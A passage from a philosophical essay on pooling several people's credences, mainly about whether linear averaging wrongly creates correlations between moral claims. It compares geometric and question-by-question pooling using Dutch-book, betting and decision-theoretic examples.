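Genest and Wagner's theorem assumes that a rule preserves independence between all pairs of propositions that can be built from the states. By Dietrich and List's count, two unrelated questions generate 16 propositions, three generate 256, and five generate more than four billion. Pennock and Wellman doubt that a modeller would care whether, for example, "the third event happens and the seventh does not" is independent of "either the second does not happen and the fourth does, or the seventh happens".

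They therefore weaken the requirement so that the pool has to preserve independence only between the primary events, the ones the modeller started with. In the moral case these would be A, B and C, but not their compounds. A rule that ignores everyone's opinions and gives all states the same credence now passes, since it always treats the primary questions as independent. An ethics committee that used this rule would remain permanently undecided about A, B and C.

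To exclude it, Pennock and Wellman require unanimity, meaning that if all members assign the same credences to the states, the pool must assign them too. With this requirement, no non-dictatorial rule of the rescaled form preserves independence among the primary questions. The argument about the divided state still applies because it used only the independence of A and B, so the scores must be weighted sums plus a constant. Unanimity removes the constant and leaves linear pooling, which can make even two questions dependent. The proof needs at least three primary questions, a condition Pennock and Wellman don't include in the statement of their result. With two, geometric pooling meets all the requirements.

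They also identify which independencies cause the problem. In the example above, both people treat A and B as independent, but not once they suppose that C is false, because if the law should not forbid both practices, that is some evidence that they aren't both wrong. The impossibility comes entirely from cases like this, where two questions are independent until one supposes an answer to a third. When two questions remain independent whatever one supposes about the others, geometric pooling keeps them independent.

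A committee might instead try to pool conditional credences. It could average its members' credences in A, in B given A, and in B given not-A, then calculate the joint credence from these averages. If every member treats A and B as independent, they will also be independent in the pooled result. If some members see a connection, the result can depend on which question comes first. In an example from Pennock and Wellman, one agent has credence 0.2 in A, 0.4 in B given A, and 0.6 in B given not-A. The other agent's corresponding credences are 0.8, 0.8 and 0.3. Averaging in this order gives a pooled credence of 0.525 in B. Starting from B instead, with the same opinions, gives 0.63. Pennock and Wellman prove that if a rule respects unanimity and pools each conditional credence separately, it can always give the same answer in either order only if it is dictatorial.

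### Racehorses and moral theories

Lehrer and Wagner did not conclude that reasonable pooling is impossible. They rejected independence preservation, on the ground that in countless cases nobody is interested in independence. Their example is a horse race. A person gives credences to the horses, and it happens that

(pₐ + p_b)(p_b + p_c) = p_b,

where pₐ is the credence that horse a wins, and so on. It follows that "a or b wins" and "b or c wins" are independent for this person. Lehrer and Wagner ask whether he would have the slightest interest in hearing this, and whether he could have been committed to it in advance. If everyone at the track happened to have credences with this property, they would hardly insist that the pool have it too. The same goes, in their view, for rival scientific hypotheses and for any case in which people begin by giving credences to a list of alternatives of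 which exactly one is true.

Rival moral theories form such a list. Suppose two people divide their credence among consequentialism, deontology, virtue ethics (which judges acts by the character they express) and contractualism (which looks for principles that nobody could reasonably reject).

| Theory | First person | Second person | Linear pool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consequentialism | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.15 |
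| Deontology | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.30 |
| Virtue ethics | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.35 |
| Contractualism | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.20 |

For both people, "the true theory is consequentialism or deontology" is independent of "the true theory is deontology or virtue ethics". The first person's credences in these disjunctions are 0.4 and 0.5, and her credence in deontology, the only theory that makes both true, is 0.2. The second person's credences are 0.5, 0.8 and 0.4. The pooled credences are 0.45, 0.65 and 0.30, and since 0.45 × 0.65 is 0.2925, the disjunctions are no longer independent. But neither person seems to have lost anything, because neither had a view about how the disjunctions are related. If the first person had moved 0.01 of her credence from virtue ethics to contractualism, they would not have been independent for her either.

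Ruth's case is different, because her joint credence in A and B follows from her view that they are unrelated. If a new argument raised her credence in A from 0.8 to 0.9, her joint credence would rise from 0.48 to 0.54 and the claims would remain independent. The racehorse objection doesn't apply to this kind of independence. Lehrer and Wagner partly concede this in a note, where they accept that a prior judgment of independence is significant in some situations, such as repeated trials of an experiment, and that averaging may then lead to "puzzling anomalies".

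The objection is still a good one against requiring a rule to preserve independence everywhere. It has less force against Pennock and Wellman's theorem, which covers only the questions people actually asked. Its force also depends on how the problem is set up. In the approach that Szabo and Modgil examine, the machine has credences in moral theories. If each theory implies an answer to A and to B, the joint credence in A and B is the total credence in the theories that endorse both. Independence between A and B would then be a numerical coincidence, much as it is for horses, even if the people who supplied the credences regard the questions as unrelated.

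Artificial compounds also provide an argument against state-wise pooling. Dietrich and List find it implausible that a group should settle its credence in "a blizzard or an interest-rate increase" without considering what its members think about blizzards and about interest rates. "A and B" is the same sort of compound for Ruth and Owen, and averaging their joint credences ignores that they reached them by multiplying their credences in A and in B. Question-by-question pooling takes this into account, and it escapes all these theorems because the group's credence in a state depends on more than the members' credences in that state.

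Finally, the theorems concern rules that have to work for every possible set of opinions. A rule that fails for some hypothetical group may still work for a real one. Gordienko and colleagues consider groups whose members agree on their credences in the propositions they are going to learn about. In their example, three people all have credence 0.7 that population ageing is straining the health and pension systems, but credences of 0.8, 0.5 and 0.4 that the country needs new policies to attract skilled immigrants. The two claims have a covariance of 0.07 in the linear pool, all of which comes from connections that the three people draw themselves. If they learn that ageing is a strain, the pooled credence in the immigration claim rises to about 0.67, whether they update before or after pooling.

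Wagner (2009), in *Peer Disagreement and Independence Preservation*, also gives up on a rule that works for every group. He accepts that when equally qualified people average their credences with equal weights, they cannot, with a few exceptions, preserve independence for every possible set of opinions. He proposes instead to take one group's opinions as given and look for a pool that preserves the common independencies that are "epistemically significant". There is one to preserve for Ruth and Owen, but there might be none for the four moral theories.

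## How to judge whether a pooled correlation is a mistake

Whether a pooled correlation is a mistake depends on what the pooled credences are supposed to represent. Ruth and Owen agree that A (raising animals for food is wrong) and B (the death penalty is always wrong) are unrelated, but averaging their credences can still link the two claims. If the average is supposed to represent the views they share, the link seems to be an error. If it is supposed to represent the credences of someone who doesn't know whether to trust Ruth or Owen, the link can be informative, because the answer to B might help that person decide whom to trust.

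### Agreement about what is relevant

In *Resolving Peer Disagreements Through Imprecise Probabilities*, Elkin and Wheeler defend a principle much like Laddaga's for peers, meaning people with the same evidence and equal skill. If every peer thinks B is irrelevant to A, and none changes her mind about this after learning that they disagree, their joint opinion should also treat B as irrelevant to A.

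The condition about not changing one's mind is easy to overlook. If Owen learned that nearly everyone who is confident of A is also confident of B, he might suspect that both convictions have a common ground he had missed. He would then stop treating the claims as independent, and the group would no longer have a shared judgment of independence for pooling to preserve. If he looked for a common ground and found none, his original judgment would be better supported.

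In *Some Problems for Convex Bayesians*, Kyburg and Pittarelli (2013) agree with Lehrer and Wagner that it isn't a mistake for a pooling method to lose an independence that is only a numerical accident. But they add that a deliberate judgment of independence can rest on reliable knowledge of causes. We don't need weather records to know that a coin toss doesn't affect the rain. Moral claims don't have causes in this sense, but Ruth's view of what each claim depends on supports her judgments of independence in much the same way.

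In *What Is the "Equal Weight View"?*, Jehle and Fitelson (2009) also worry that averaging could change what someone chooses in Newcomb's problem. In this problem, a reliable predictor has put $1 million in a closed box only if it predicted that you would take that box alone and leave a second one, which holds a smaller sum. Some people take both boxes because their choice can no longer change what is in the closed one. The usual analysis of this reasoning assumes that the choice and the contents are independent, given a hypothesis about what causes what. If averaging destroys that independence, someone who would have taken both boxes could take only the closed one merely because she disagreed with a peer about some probabilities, even if they agreed completely about the causes.

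Averaging can even reverse a connection that everyone accepts. In an example from Jehle and Fitelson, two people have these credences about a pair of propositions:

| | First person | Second person | Pool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both true | 0.10 | 0.55 | 0.325 |
| Only the first true | 0.20 | 0.25 | 0.225 |
| Only the second true | 0.30 | 0.15 | 0.225 |
| Neither true | 0.40 | 0.05 | 0.225 |

When they suppose the first proposition is true, both people become less confident in the second. The first person's credence falls from 0.40 to 0.33, and the second person's from 0.70 to 0.69. (The printed figure for the second person, 0.5909, should be 0.6875.) But the pooled credence rises from 0.55 to 0.59, because the between-person covariance of 0.0375 outweighs the average within-person covariance of −0.015. This is harder to defend than Ruth and Owen's case, because the pool reverses a connection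 that both people see, whereas Ruth and Owen's pool adds one that neither of them sees.

### A set of bets that always loses

A Dutch book is a set of bets that a person considers fair individually but that together lose them money whatever happens. Many philosophers take vulnerability to a Dutch book as a sign that a person's credences are irrational. Kyburg and Pittarelli used a betting argument of this general kind against averaging, and Elkin and Wheeler adapted it. Elkin and Pettigrew give the version that is easiest to check.

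Bill has credence 1/4 that a biased coin lands heads and 7/10 that it rains today. Sue has credence 3/5 in heads and 2/5 in rain. Both think the coin and the weather are independent. With equal weights, their pooled credences are 0.425 in heads and 0.55 in rain. A bookie asks to buy four bets from them, one for each combination of coin and weather outcomes. Each bet pays $1,000 if its combination occurs.

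| | Pooled joint credence | Product of the pooled credences | Price the bookie pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heads and rain | 0.2075 | 0.23375 | $207.50 |
| Tails and rain | 0.3425 | 0.31625 | $316.25 |
| Heads and no rain | 0.2175 | 0.19125 | $191.25 |
| Tails and no rain | 0.2325 | 0.25875 | $232.50 |
| Total | 1 | 1 | $947.50 |

Exactly one combination will occur, so Bill and Sue must pay out $1,000. They have received only $947.50, so they lose $52.50 however the coin lands and whatever the weather. Elkin and Pettigrew conclude that independence preservation is a requirement worth meeting, and that Bill and Sue are responsible for a loss that a better pooling rule would have prevented.

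But the last column mixes two sets of prices. The prices for "heads and rain" and "tails and no rain" come from the pooled joint credences, and the other two come from multiplying the pooled credences in the single propositions. If Bill and Sue used the pooled joint credences throughout, they would charge $342.50 for the second bet and $217.50 for the third, and the four prices would add up to $1,000. If they multiplied throughout, the prices would also add up to $1,000. Either way, the bookie would have no guaranteed profit.

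If Bill and Sue really consider both sets of prices fair, the bookie can make money with two trades instead of four bets. He can buy the bet on heads and rain from them for $207.50 and sell it back for $233.75. Anyone who accepts two prices for the same thing can lose money this way, whether or not they have pooled any opinions.

In the four-bet version, the loss is always twice the size of the between-person covariance times the payout. For Bill and Sue the covariance is −0.02625, which gives the $52.50 loss. For Ruth and Owen it is 0.06, so they would lose $120 on the same stakes if they averaged their joint credences and still insisted that A and B were unrelated.

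The argument shows that a group can't consistently do both, but it doesn't show which of the two the group should give up. Elkin and Pettigrew themselves locate the error in Bill and Sue's "maintaining" that the coin and the weather are uncorrelated after pooling. Independence preservation follows only if we also assume that a group must keep its members' shared judgments of independence, which is the point in dispute. Kyburg and Pittarelli explicitly say that averaged odds are coherent.

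Elkin and Wheeler's bets are less damaging than Bill and Sue's because they don't guarantee a loss. Two meteorologists sell a pair of tickets at prices based on the pooled joint credences and buy a pair at prices based on the products. They make a profit of €33.75 if it stays dry, but they have an expected loss under either set of credences, provided that one of the tickets costs €34.20 instead of the printed €32.20. The same rebuttal applies, because the meteorologists would have to use two sets of prices.

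### Paying to see an irrelevant coin

Elkin and Wheeler anticipated this reply. They say that if the meteorologists use the pooled joint credences throughout, nobody can guarantee them a loss, but the meteorologists should then be willing to pay to see a coin toss before forecasting the rain. Elkin and Wheeler find this absurd, and it seems a better argument than the one about bets.

The first meteorologist has credence 0.4 in rain tomorrow and 0.2 in heads today, and the second has 0.55 and 0.6. Both think the coin is irrelevant to the rain. The pooled credence in rain is 0.475, but it rises to 0.5125 after heads. Suppose they can jointly accept or decline a bet that wins €100 if it rains and loses €100 if it doesn't. By the pooled credences, they should decline it if they can't see the coin first. If they can, they should accept after heads and decline after tails. That plan has a pooled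 expected value of €1, so they should pay up to €1 to see the coin, even though both of them consider it useless.

It looks less absurd if one calculates what each of them expects from the options:

| | First meteorologist | Second meteorologist | Pool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always decline | €0 | €0 | €0 |
| Always accept | −€20 | €10 | −€5 |
| Accept only after heads | −€4 | €6 | €1 |
| Accept only if a fair coin lands heads | −€10 | €5 | −€2.50 |

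The first meteorologist wants to decline and the second wants to accept. If they can't agree, they could toss a fair coin to decide, but both would expect to do better using the biased coin, with tails favoring the first and heads the second. The first expects it to land tails and the second thinks heads more likely, so each expects to get their way more than half the time. Seeing how the coin lands is useful to them because they disagree about it, even though it can't help anyone forecast the rain.

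Ruth and Owen could make the same bargain by agreeing to follow Ruth's view of farming if B turns out to be true and Owen's if it turns out to be false. Ruth has credence 0.6 that she would win and Owen has credence 0.8 that he would, so both should prefer this to a fair coin toss. There is nothing wrong with the bargain as a compromise between two people who have to act together, but it gives no one a reason to think that B makes A more likely.

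### Raiffa's theorem

The case for keeping the correlation starts from what happens to a linear pool when the group learns something. Let E be the proposition learned. From the definition of conditional credence,

pool(X given E) = [w₁p₁(E)p₁(X given E) + … + wₙpₙ(E)pₙ(X given E)] / [w₁p₁(E) + … + wₙpₙ(E)].

This is again a linear pool. It averages the members' own credences in X given E, but each person's weight has changed to

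wᵢ′ = wᵢpᵢ(E) / pool(E).

Learning E therefore multiplies each person's weight by their prior credence in E, then rescales the weights to add up to 1. Elkin and Pettigrew credit the two-person version of this result to Raiffa (1968).

Learning B multiplies Ruth's weight by 0.6 and Owen's by 0.2. After rescaling, she has 3/4 of the weight and he has 1/4. This change in weights accounts for the whole spillover from B to A.

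A pooled correlation can be desirable. In an example from Elkin and Pettigrew, Daniel and Fang are at the races, wondering whether a horse called Sugar will win today. Daniel thinks it very likely that she won yesterday, and Fang thinks it very unlikely. They seem equally expert, so their opinions start with equal weight. Then they read in a newspaper that she did win yesterday. Daniel now has the better track record, so it seems right to give his opinion about today's race more weight.

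The disagreement can be more extreme. Yang (2024), in *(Non-)Commutative Aggregation*, imagines two experts advising on the severity of a disease outbreak. Alice has credence 0.9 that there is no outbreak and 0.1 that there is a mild one, while Bob is certain of a severe one. They then learn that there is an outbreak. Alice is now certain that it is mild, and Bob is still certain that it is severe. Someone who first met them at this point might give them equal weight, but someone who had pooled their earlier opinions equally would now give Alice a weight of 1/11, because she had thought any outbreak unlikely.

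These examples violate a requirement that statisticians call external Bayesianity. A pooling rule meets it if updating the members' credences on E and then pooling them gives the same result as pooling them first and then updating the pool. Linear pooling with fixed weights doesn't meet this requirement. Under a 1964 theorem by Madansky, which Elkin and Pettigrew state for two people, the two orders give the same credence in X only if one person has all the weight, both have the same credence in E, or both have the same credence in X given E. If both people treat X and E as independent, these are also the conditions under which their pool preserves that independence.

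Some people find external Bayesianity compelling. Elkin and Pettigrew describe a company board that is liable for an injury if its collective credence that the product would cause harm was above some threshold. The verdict would be arbitrary if it depended on whether an investigator pooled or updated first. Ruth and Owen's pool has this problem. If both become certain of B, averaging their updated credences in A with the original weights gives 0.50, while conditioning the original pool on B gives 0.65. The result would therefore exceed a threshold of 0.60 only if the investigator pooled first.

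Yang thinks the requirement is too strong and proposes a weaker one. The two orders have to agree only if the experts had the same credence in every state that E rules out. In that case they also had the same credence in E, so learning E is no evidence about which expert is the better predictor. Linear pooling meets this weaker requirement.

### Whose credences are right?

Raiffa's formula has the form of Bayes' rule. This suggests reading w₁ as someone's credence that the first person's credences are the right ones to have, w₂ as the same for the second person, and so on. The overall credence in X is then the average of the credences each person would recommend, weighted by the chance that each person is the right one to follow. Learning E counts in favour of the people who gave it higher credence.

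On this reading, a correlation that no member believes in can be correct. Suppose a coin lands heads with probability either 0.1 or 0.5, and both possibilities are equally likely. The tosses are independent on each hypothesis about the coin. But if the first toss lands heads, the credence that the second will too should rise from 0.30 to 0.43, because heads is evidence for the higher probability. Someone who treated the tosses as independent overall could learn nothing about the second from the first.

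Kyburg and Pittarelli built their betting argument on the same numbers. The person who averages 0.1 and 0.5 buys a ticket for $13 that pays $100 if two tosses both land heads, and sells one for $25.50 that pays $150 if the first lands heads and the second tails. If the true probability of heads is p, the opponent's expected profit in dollars is −250p² + 150p − 12.50. This is zero when p is 0.1 or 0.5 and positive in between, with a maximum of $10 at 0.3. So the averaged prices are fair if one of the two hypotheses is true, but the person who bets at them loses money in the long run if p is between 0.1 and 0.5.

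In ethics, this reading makes the strong assumption that one member of the group has the right credences on both questions. It isn't obvious what makes a credence of 0.8 in a moral claim right. Perhaps the right credence is the one that all the arguments together support, but that could easily be 0.5, between Ruth's and Owen's, and then the pool would be in the same position as Kyburg and Pittarelli's gambler.

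The reading also requires that there be something to learn. Daniel and Fang could learn from a newspaper, but no newspaper will report that the death penalty is always wrong. An argument may persuade people, or a parliament may pass a law. A law is hardly evidence that Ruth has been the better judge of ethics. An argument might be, if Owen knew it and wrongly dismissed it. If he had never heard it, his low credence in B was no sign of bad judgment. Conditioning a linear pool on B cuts his weight from 1/2 to 1/4 in either case.

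Finally, the reading assumes that being right about B makes someone more credible about A. That is plausible for two races with the same horse, but much less so for a coin and the weather, which is why Elkin and Wheeler's example seems absurd. Moral questions probably vary. Someone who is careful and impartial about one may well be the same about another, but a person can think deeply about punishment without ever having thought about animals.

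One can put a number on this assumption. Let t be the credence that whoever is right about A is, for that reason, also right about B. With the remaining credence, 1 − t, who is right about one question has nothing to do with who is right about the other. Then

covariance between A and B = t × (between-person covariance).

The formula gives linear pooling when t = 1 and question-by-question pooling when t = 0. Someone who thinks that moral judgment carries over only a little might set t = 0.2. Learning that B is true would then raise Ruth and Owen's pooled credence in A from 0.50 to 0.53, instead of to 0.65 as under linear pooling. Linear pooling assumes the most carryover that the formula allows, which seems hard to justify for two questions that all the members consider unrelated.

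The assumption becomes more dangerous as the number of questions grows. Suppose two camps have equal weight, and one has credence 0.9 in each of several unrelated claims while the other has 0.1. If one claim turns out to be true, the first camp's weight rises from 0.50 to 0.90. If a second does too, that weight rises to almost 0.99, and the pooled credence in any remaining claim is 0.89, almost the same as the first camp's.

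Some philosophers would object to giving people fixed weights at all. Weatherson (2021), in *Mixing Expert Opinion*, argues that other people's credences are evidence like any other, and that the right response depends on how their sources of information are related. In his main example, someone has secretly marked one of 50 marbles, half of them white, and two experts each see a jar that contains the marked marble and nine others. Both report credence 0.7 that the marked marble is white. If someone replaced the other nine marbles between their inspections, a listener should have credence of about 0.84. If both experts saw the same marbles, the listener should stay at 0.7. An average gives 0.7 in both cases.

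(Weatherson also cites proofs by Gallow and by Bradley that averaging is incompatible with treating opinions as evidence. One should be careful with this part of the literature, because Dawid and Mortera (2020), in *Resolving some contradictions in the theory of linear opinion pools*, report an error that invalidates the main result of a 2018 article by Bradley on linear pools.)

On Weatherson's approach, a listener would ask why Ruth is confident of both claims. B can support A if the listener thinks that one general attitude lies behind both opinions and that B would vindicate it, but not if Ruth has separate reasons for each. The linear pool gives the same correlation in both cases, so it can't by itself be a judgment about Ruth's reliability. Someone has to make that judgment and then check whether the pooled correlation fits it.

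### When two agreements conflict

Another argument for linear pooling doesn't depend on reliability. In the example of the two camps, one camp has credence 0.9 in each of A and B, and the other has credence 0.1 in each. Everyone treats the claims as independent. The first camp's credence that A and B are either both true or both false is therefore 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1, or 0.82. The second camp's is 0.1 × 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.9, which is also 0.82.

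The camps agree that A and B are independent and that there is an 82% chance that they have the same answer. The pool can't preserve both agreements if it assigns each claim a 50% probability.

| | Credence in A | Credence in B | Same answer | Independent? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First camp | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.82 | Yes |
| Second camp | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.82 | Yes |
| Linear pool | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.82 | No |
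| Question-by-question pool | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.50 | Yes |

If two claims are independent and each has credence 0.5, the credence that they are both true or both false must be 0.5. Geometric pooling also gives 0.5 here. The objection that linear pooling overrides a unanimous judgment therefore applies to the alternatives too.

But the two agreements don't seem equally good. Both camps treat A and B as independent because they see no connection between them. Both also give 0.82 to "the same answer", but the first does so because it expects both claims to be true, and the second because it expects both to be false. If they discussed it, each would think the other had reached the right number by mistake. Lehrer and Wagner ask why a pool should preserve shared independence when people disagree about the probabilities behind it. That is a fair question, but it is at least as strong an objection to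 preserving the 0.82.

That number can still matter for decisions. Suppose both camps agree that a project is worth 1 if A and B have the same answer and −2 if they don't, while doing nothing is worth 0. Both camps calculate an expected value of 0.82 − 0.36 = 0.46 and want to go ahead. The linear pool gives the same value. The question-by-question pool gives 0.5 − 1 = −0.5, so using it would mean rejecting a project that everyone supports.

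Philippe Mongin showed in 1995 that this problem is general, and Elkin and Pettigrew derive the following version from his result. Suppose that everyone has the same utility function, which is a numerical measure of how good each outcome would be. If every member expects one option to be better than another, linear pooling also gives that option the higher expected utility, because the pool's expected utility is the weighted average of the members' expected utilities. With any other rule that returns a single set of credences, there are some opinions and some pair of options for which everyone prefers the first option but the second has higher expected utility on the pooled credences. Elkin and Pettigrew's example is three effective altruists who rank charities by how much pleasure and how little pain they expect from each. They share the same values and differ only in their credences, so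 they would have good reason to pool linearly.

I doubt that this helps linear pooling much in ethics, because people who pool moral credences seldom have the same utility function. Two people may both think it wrong to raise animals for food, but one compares it to a parking offence and the other to murder. The guarantee doesn't hold without shared utilities. Elkin and Pettigrew describe Jasper and Kamal, who are deciding whether to see a film that could be a nature documentary or a heist movie. Jasper has credence 3/4 that it is a documentary, and he assigns a utility of 3 to seeing a documentary and −5 to seeing a heist movie. Kamal has credence 3/4 that it is a heist movie, and his utilities are the reverse. Both expect a utility of 1 from going and 0 from staying at home. But their linear pool gives each kind of film a credence of 1/2, so going has an expected utility of −1 for both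 of them. Mongin also proved that no pooling rule of this sort can avoid such cases when utilities differ.

Many moral decisions don't depend on the joint credence. A government that decides separately about farms and executions needs only its credences in A and in B, which are the same under linear and question-by-question pooling. If the stakes on the two questions add up, both pools also give any package of measures the same expected value. The choice of pool matters only if the value of a measure depends on the combination of answers, as it did with the project, or after someone has settled one of the questions.

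### Questions to ask of a given correlation

Someone who finds a correlation in a real pool can usually judge it by asking the following:

- How much of it comes from connections that people draw themselves? The within-person part of the covariance is no mistake of pooling. If the pooled correlation has the opposite sign to the connection that most members see, as in Jehle and Fitelson's example, nobody should use it for inference without a strong independent reason.
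- Would people still call the questions unrelated if their credence in one of them changed, and after they had seen how opinions are distributed? If so, they have a considered judgment of independence and the pooler needs a reason to override it.
- What are the pooled credences for? As a description of the population, they can show a correlation that is perfectly accurate: people who are confident of one claim really do tend to be confident of the other. Two parties who need a compromise may also be content with it. It is a mistake mainly when someone treats it as evidence about ethics.
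- Would being right about one question make a person more credible on the other? If the pooler can't say why it would, t should be close to zero and so should the spillover.
- How would anyone settle one of the questions? A law or a committee vote gives no reason to change people's weights. After a new argument, it is better to ask the members again and pool their new credences than to condition the old pool.
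- Does any decision depend on both answers together? If so, and everyone prefers the same option, it is worth finding out whether they have the same reasons. A preference that would disappear as soon as the members compared notes is a weak argument for keeping the correlation.

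## Choosing a pooling rule when independence matters

Someone who decides a pooled correlation is a mistake can remove it with another pooling rule. But every alternative lacks something linear pooling provides, so the choice depends on what the pooled credences are for. *Fusion of Probability Density Functions* (Koliander, El-Laham and colleagues, 2022), a survey of pooling methods for fields such as signal processing, likewise finds that no rule is best for every application.

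We can compare the pooling rules using the two camps, given equal weight. Camp 1 has credence 0.8 in A (raising animals for food is wrong) and 0.7 in B (the death penalty is always wrong). Camp 2 has credence 0.3 in A and 0.2 in B. Both camps treat the claims as independent. Linear pooling gives 0.55 in A, 0.45 in B and 0.31 in both, but if the claims were still independent after pooling, the credence in both would be 0.55 × 0.45 = 0.2475. The calculations below are original except where an author is named.

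### Geometric pooling

With two equally weighted camps, geometric pooling takes the square root of the product of their credences in each state, then divides each of the four results by their sum.

| State | Camp 1 | Camp 2 | Square root of the product | Geometric pool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both true | 0.56 | 0.06 | 0.183 | 0.2455 |
| Only A true | 0.24 | 0.24 | 0.240 | 0.3215 |
| Only B true | 0.14 | 0.14 | 0.140 | 0.1875 |
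| Neither true | 0.06 | 0.56 | 0.183 | 0.2455 |

The pooled credences are about 0.567 in A and 0.433 in B. Their product is 0.2455, so the claims are still independent. The reason is easiest to see from the odds ratio, a standard measure of association between two yes-or-no questions:

odds ratio = p(both) × p(neither) / (p(only A) × p(only B)).

The odds ratio between two claims is 1 if they are independent, above 1 if each supports the other, and below 1 if each counts against the other. When a geometric pool is taken over the four combinations of truth values, the rescaling cancels out of the odds ratio, so the pool's odds ratio is the weighted geometric mean of the members' odds ratios. If the claims are independent for every member, they are therefore independent in the pool.

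If some members see a connection between the claims, the geometric pool contains a weaker version of it. The opponent of all deliberate killing, who had credences of 0.8 in A, 0.6 in B and 0.55 in both, has an odds ratio of 6.6. Owen's is 1, and their geometric pool has an odds ratio of about 2.6. Their disagreement about how likely each claim is does not affect the pooled ratio.

The drawback so far is small. Geometric pooling gives credences near 0 or 1 more influence, so the pooled credences in single claims are no longer ordinary averages. But it also satisfies external Bayesianity, so it doesn't matter whether a group pools before or after its members learn something.

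Pennock and Wellman prove a more general result for longer lists of questions. It concerns any one question and any division of the others into two groups. If every member thinks that the second group is irrelevant to the chosen question once the answers to the first group are known, the same holds in the geometric pool. For example, people might think that A and B are connected only through a third claim, that all deliberate killing is wrong. If every member treats A and B as independent given that this claim is true, and also given that it is false, then A and B are conditionally independent in the pool too, however much the members disagree about the third claim.

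Pennock and Wellman use this to represent a pool as a network of questions. Each person's network has a line between two questions unless that person would treat them as independent after learning the answers to all the others. The geometric pool needs a line only where at least one person's network has one, while the linear pool would generally need a line between every pair.

### When a third question depends on both

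This guarantee doesn't hold for A and B if another question depends on both of them. In the earlier five-state example, C could be true only if both practices were wrong. Let C now be the broader claim "the law should forbid both practices", which could be true or false in any of the four states, giving eight states. The same two people each have credence 0.5 in A and in B. Conditional on both practices being wrong, one still has credence 0.9 in C and the other 0.1. Otherwise, both have credence 0.1 in C. The geometric pool is the same as before, with credence 0.444 in A, 0.444 in B and 0.167 in both, whereas independence would require 0.198 in both.

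The correlation comes from the way geometric pooling treats disagreement about C. Suppose that, in a given state of A and B, two equally weighted people have credences c₁ and c₂ in C. Pooling over the finer states multiplies the result for that state, before rescaling, by

overlap = √(c₁c₂) + √((1 − c₁)(1 − c₂)).

The overlap is 1 if they agree about C and less than 1 if they don't. Here it is 0.6 when both practices are wrong and 1 in the other three states, so "both" loses 40% of its share before rescaling because they disagree about what the law should do. A third question doesn't change the pooled result for A and B if the overlap is the same in every state, as it is when nobody connects that question with A or B.

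If the two camps disagree about C in the same way, adding C to the questionnaire lowers their pooled credence in A from 0.567 to 0.520 and in B from 0.433 to 0.371. It also makes A and B negatively correlated, so learning A lowers the pooled credence in B from 0.371 to 0.314. Under linear pooling, learning A raised it from 0.45 to 0.56. Anyone who wanted to lower the pooled credence in B could therefore do so by adding a question that divides people only if both practices are wrong.

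Disagreement about details can change the pool even if there is only one question. In an example from Elkin and Pettigrew, Rodrigo has credence 1/6 in heavy rain, 1/3 in light rain and 1/2 in no rain. Stefan has 1/3, 1/6 and 1/2. Their geometric pool over these three states gives no rain a credence of about 0.515 (the printed figure is 0.52), although both have credence 0.5 in it. If the pooler distinguishes only between rain and no rain, the pooled credence in no rain is 0.5. The pooled credence in A would change in the same way if a questionnaire asked people whether raising animals for food is wrong because of the suffering or because of the killing.

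A pooler can avoid this by first pooling A and B over their four joint states and then pooling the credences in C given each state. That keeps A and B independent, but someone has to decide that C comes after A and B.

### Zeros and near-zeros

A credence of 0 acts as a veto in geometric pooling. If any member with positive weight gives a state credence 0, the product for that state is 0, however many others think it likely.

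Suppose one person is certain that A is false and has credence 0.9 in B, while another is certain that B is false and has credence 0.9 in A. Together they rule out every state except the one in which neither practice is wrong. Geometric pooling therefore gives that state credence 1, although both people gave it only 0.1. If one person is certain of A and another is certain that A is false, no state is left and the pool is undefined. This makes geometric pooling useless for the approach that Szabo and Modgil examine, which counts every endorsement as certainty.

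Very low credences cause a milder version of the problem. If nine of ten committee members have credence 0.9 in A and the tenth has credence one in a million, the geometric pool is 0.64 and the linear pool is 0.81. If the tenth member's credence were one in a billion, the geometric pool would be 0.48. Few people could say which of these two credences better describes their view of farming, but the choice determines whether the committee leans towards A or against it. Restricting credences to between 0.01 and 0.99 would raise the geometric pool to 0.82, but the result would then depend on the limits chosen.

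The weights in geometric pooling add up to 1. Elkin and Pettigrew also discuss multiplicative rules whose weights add up to more than 1, often to the number of people. If two people both have credence 0.8 in A and their weights add up to 2, their pooled credence is 0.94. That could be reasonable if they had separate evidence, like two doctors who each ran their own test. It's harder to defend if they have read the same arguments about animals.

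### Pooling each question separately

Question-by-question pooling is the most direct way to keep A and B independent. It averages the credences in A and in B separately, then multiplies the two averages, which for the two camps gives 0.55 × 0.45 = 0.2475. The credences in the single claims are the same as in the linear pool, and adding C to the questionnaire can't change them. People also have to supply fewer numbers. With five questions, each person gives 5 credences instead of the 31 needed to cover all 32 states.

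This is the simplest case of what Dietrich and List (2017), in *Probabilistic opinion pooling generalized. Part two*, call the premise-based approach. A group first pools its members' credences in the basic propositions, or premises, and then works out its credences in combinations of them. Dietrich and List suggest that the group's credence in "rain and heat" could depend on its credences in rain and in heat and an estimate of how strongly the two are correlated. The group could get that estimate by pooling its members' own estimates of the correlation.

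Question-by-question pooling sets the estimated correlation to zero. This is right for Ruth and Owen, but wrong if some members see a connection. The opponent of all killing has a correlation of about 0.36 between A and B, and Owen has none, so their average is 0.18. With their pooled credences of 0.5 and 0.4, this gives a joint credence of about 0.244. Multiplying the pooled credences would give 0.20. Linear pooling gives 0.295 because it adds the effect of their disagreement.

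Averaging people's correlations can give a value that the pool cannot have. Suppose one person has credence 0.1 in A and 0.9 in B and is certain that A implies B, while another has credence 0.5 in each and is certain that A and B are both true or both false. Their correlations are 0.11 and 1, which average 0.56. To match that average, the pool would need a joint credence of 0.33, which is impossible because its credence in A is only 0.30. Taking the geometric mean of people's odds ratios is safer, since any positive, finite odds ratio is compatible with any two credences strictly between 0 and 1. For the opponent of all killing and Owen, this method gives a joint credence of about 0.255.

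### Who decides which questions are basic?

Dietrich and List acknowledge that no purely formal test separates basic propositions from the rest. They mention a linguistic test, which counts a proposition as basic if a suitable language can express it without joining sentences by words like "and" or "or", but the result depends on the choice of language. They also offer a second definition, on which a premise is any proposition for which the group's credence should depend only on the members' credences in it. This definition doesn't depend on the choice of language, but it doesn't help anyone choose which propositions to treat as premises.

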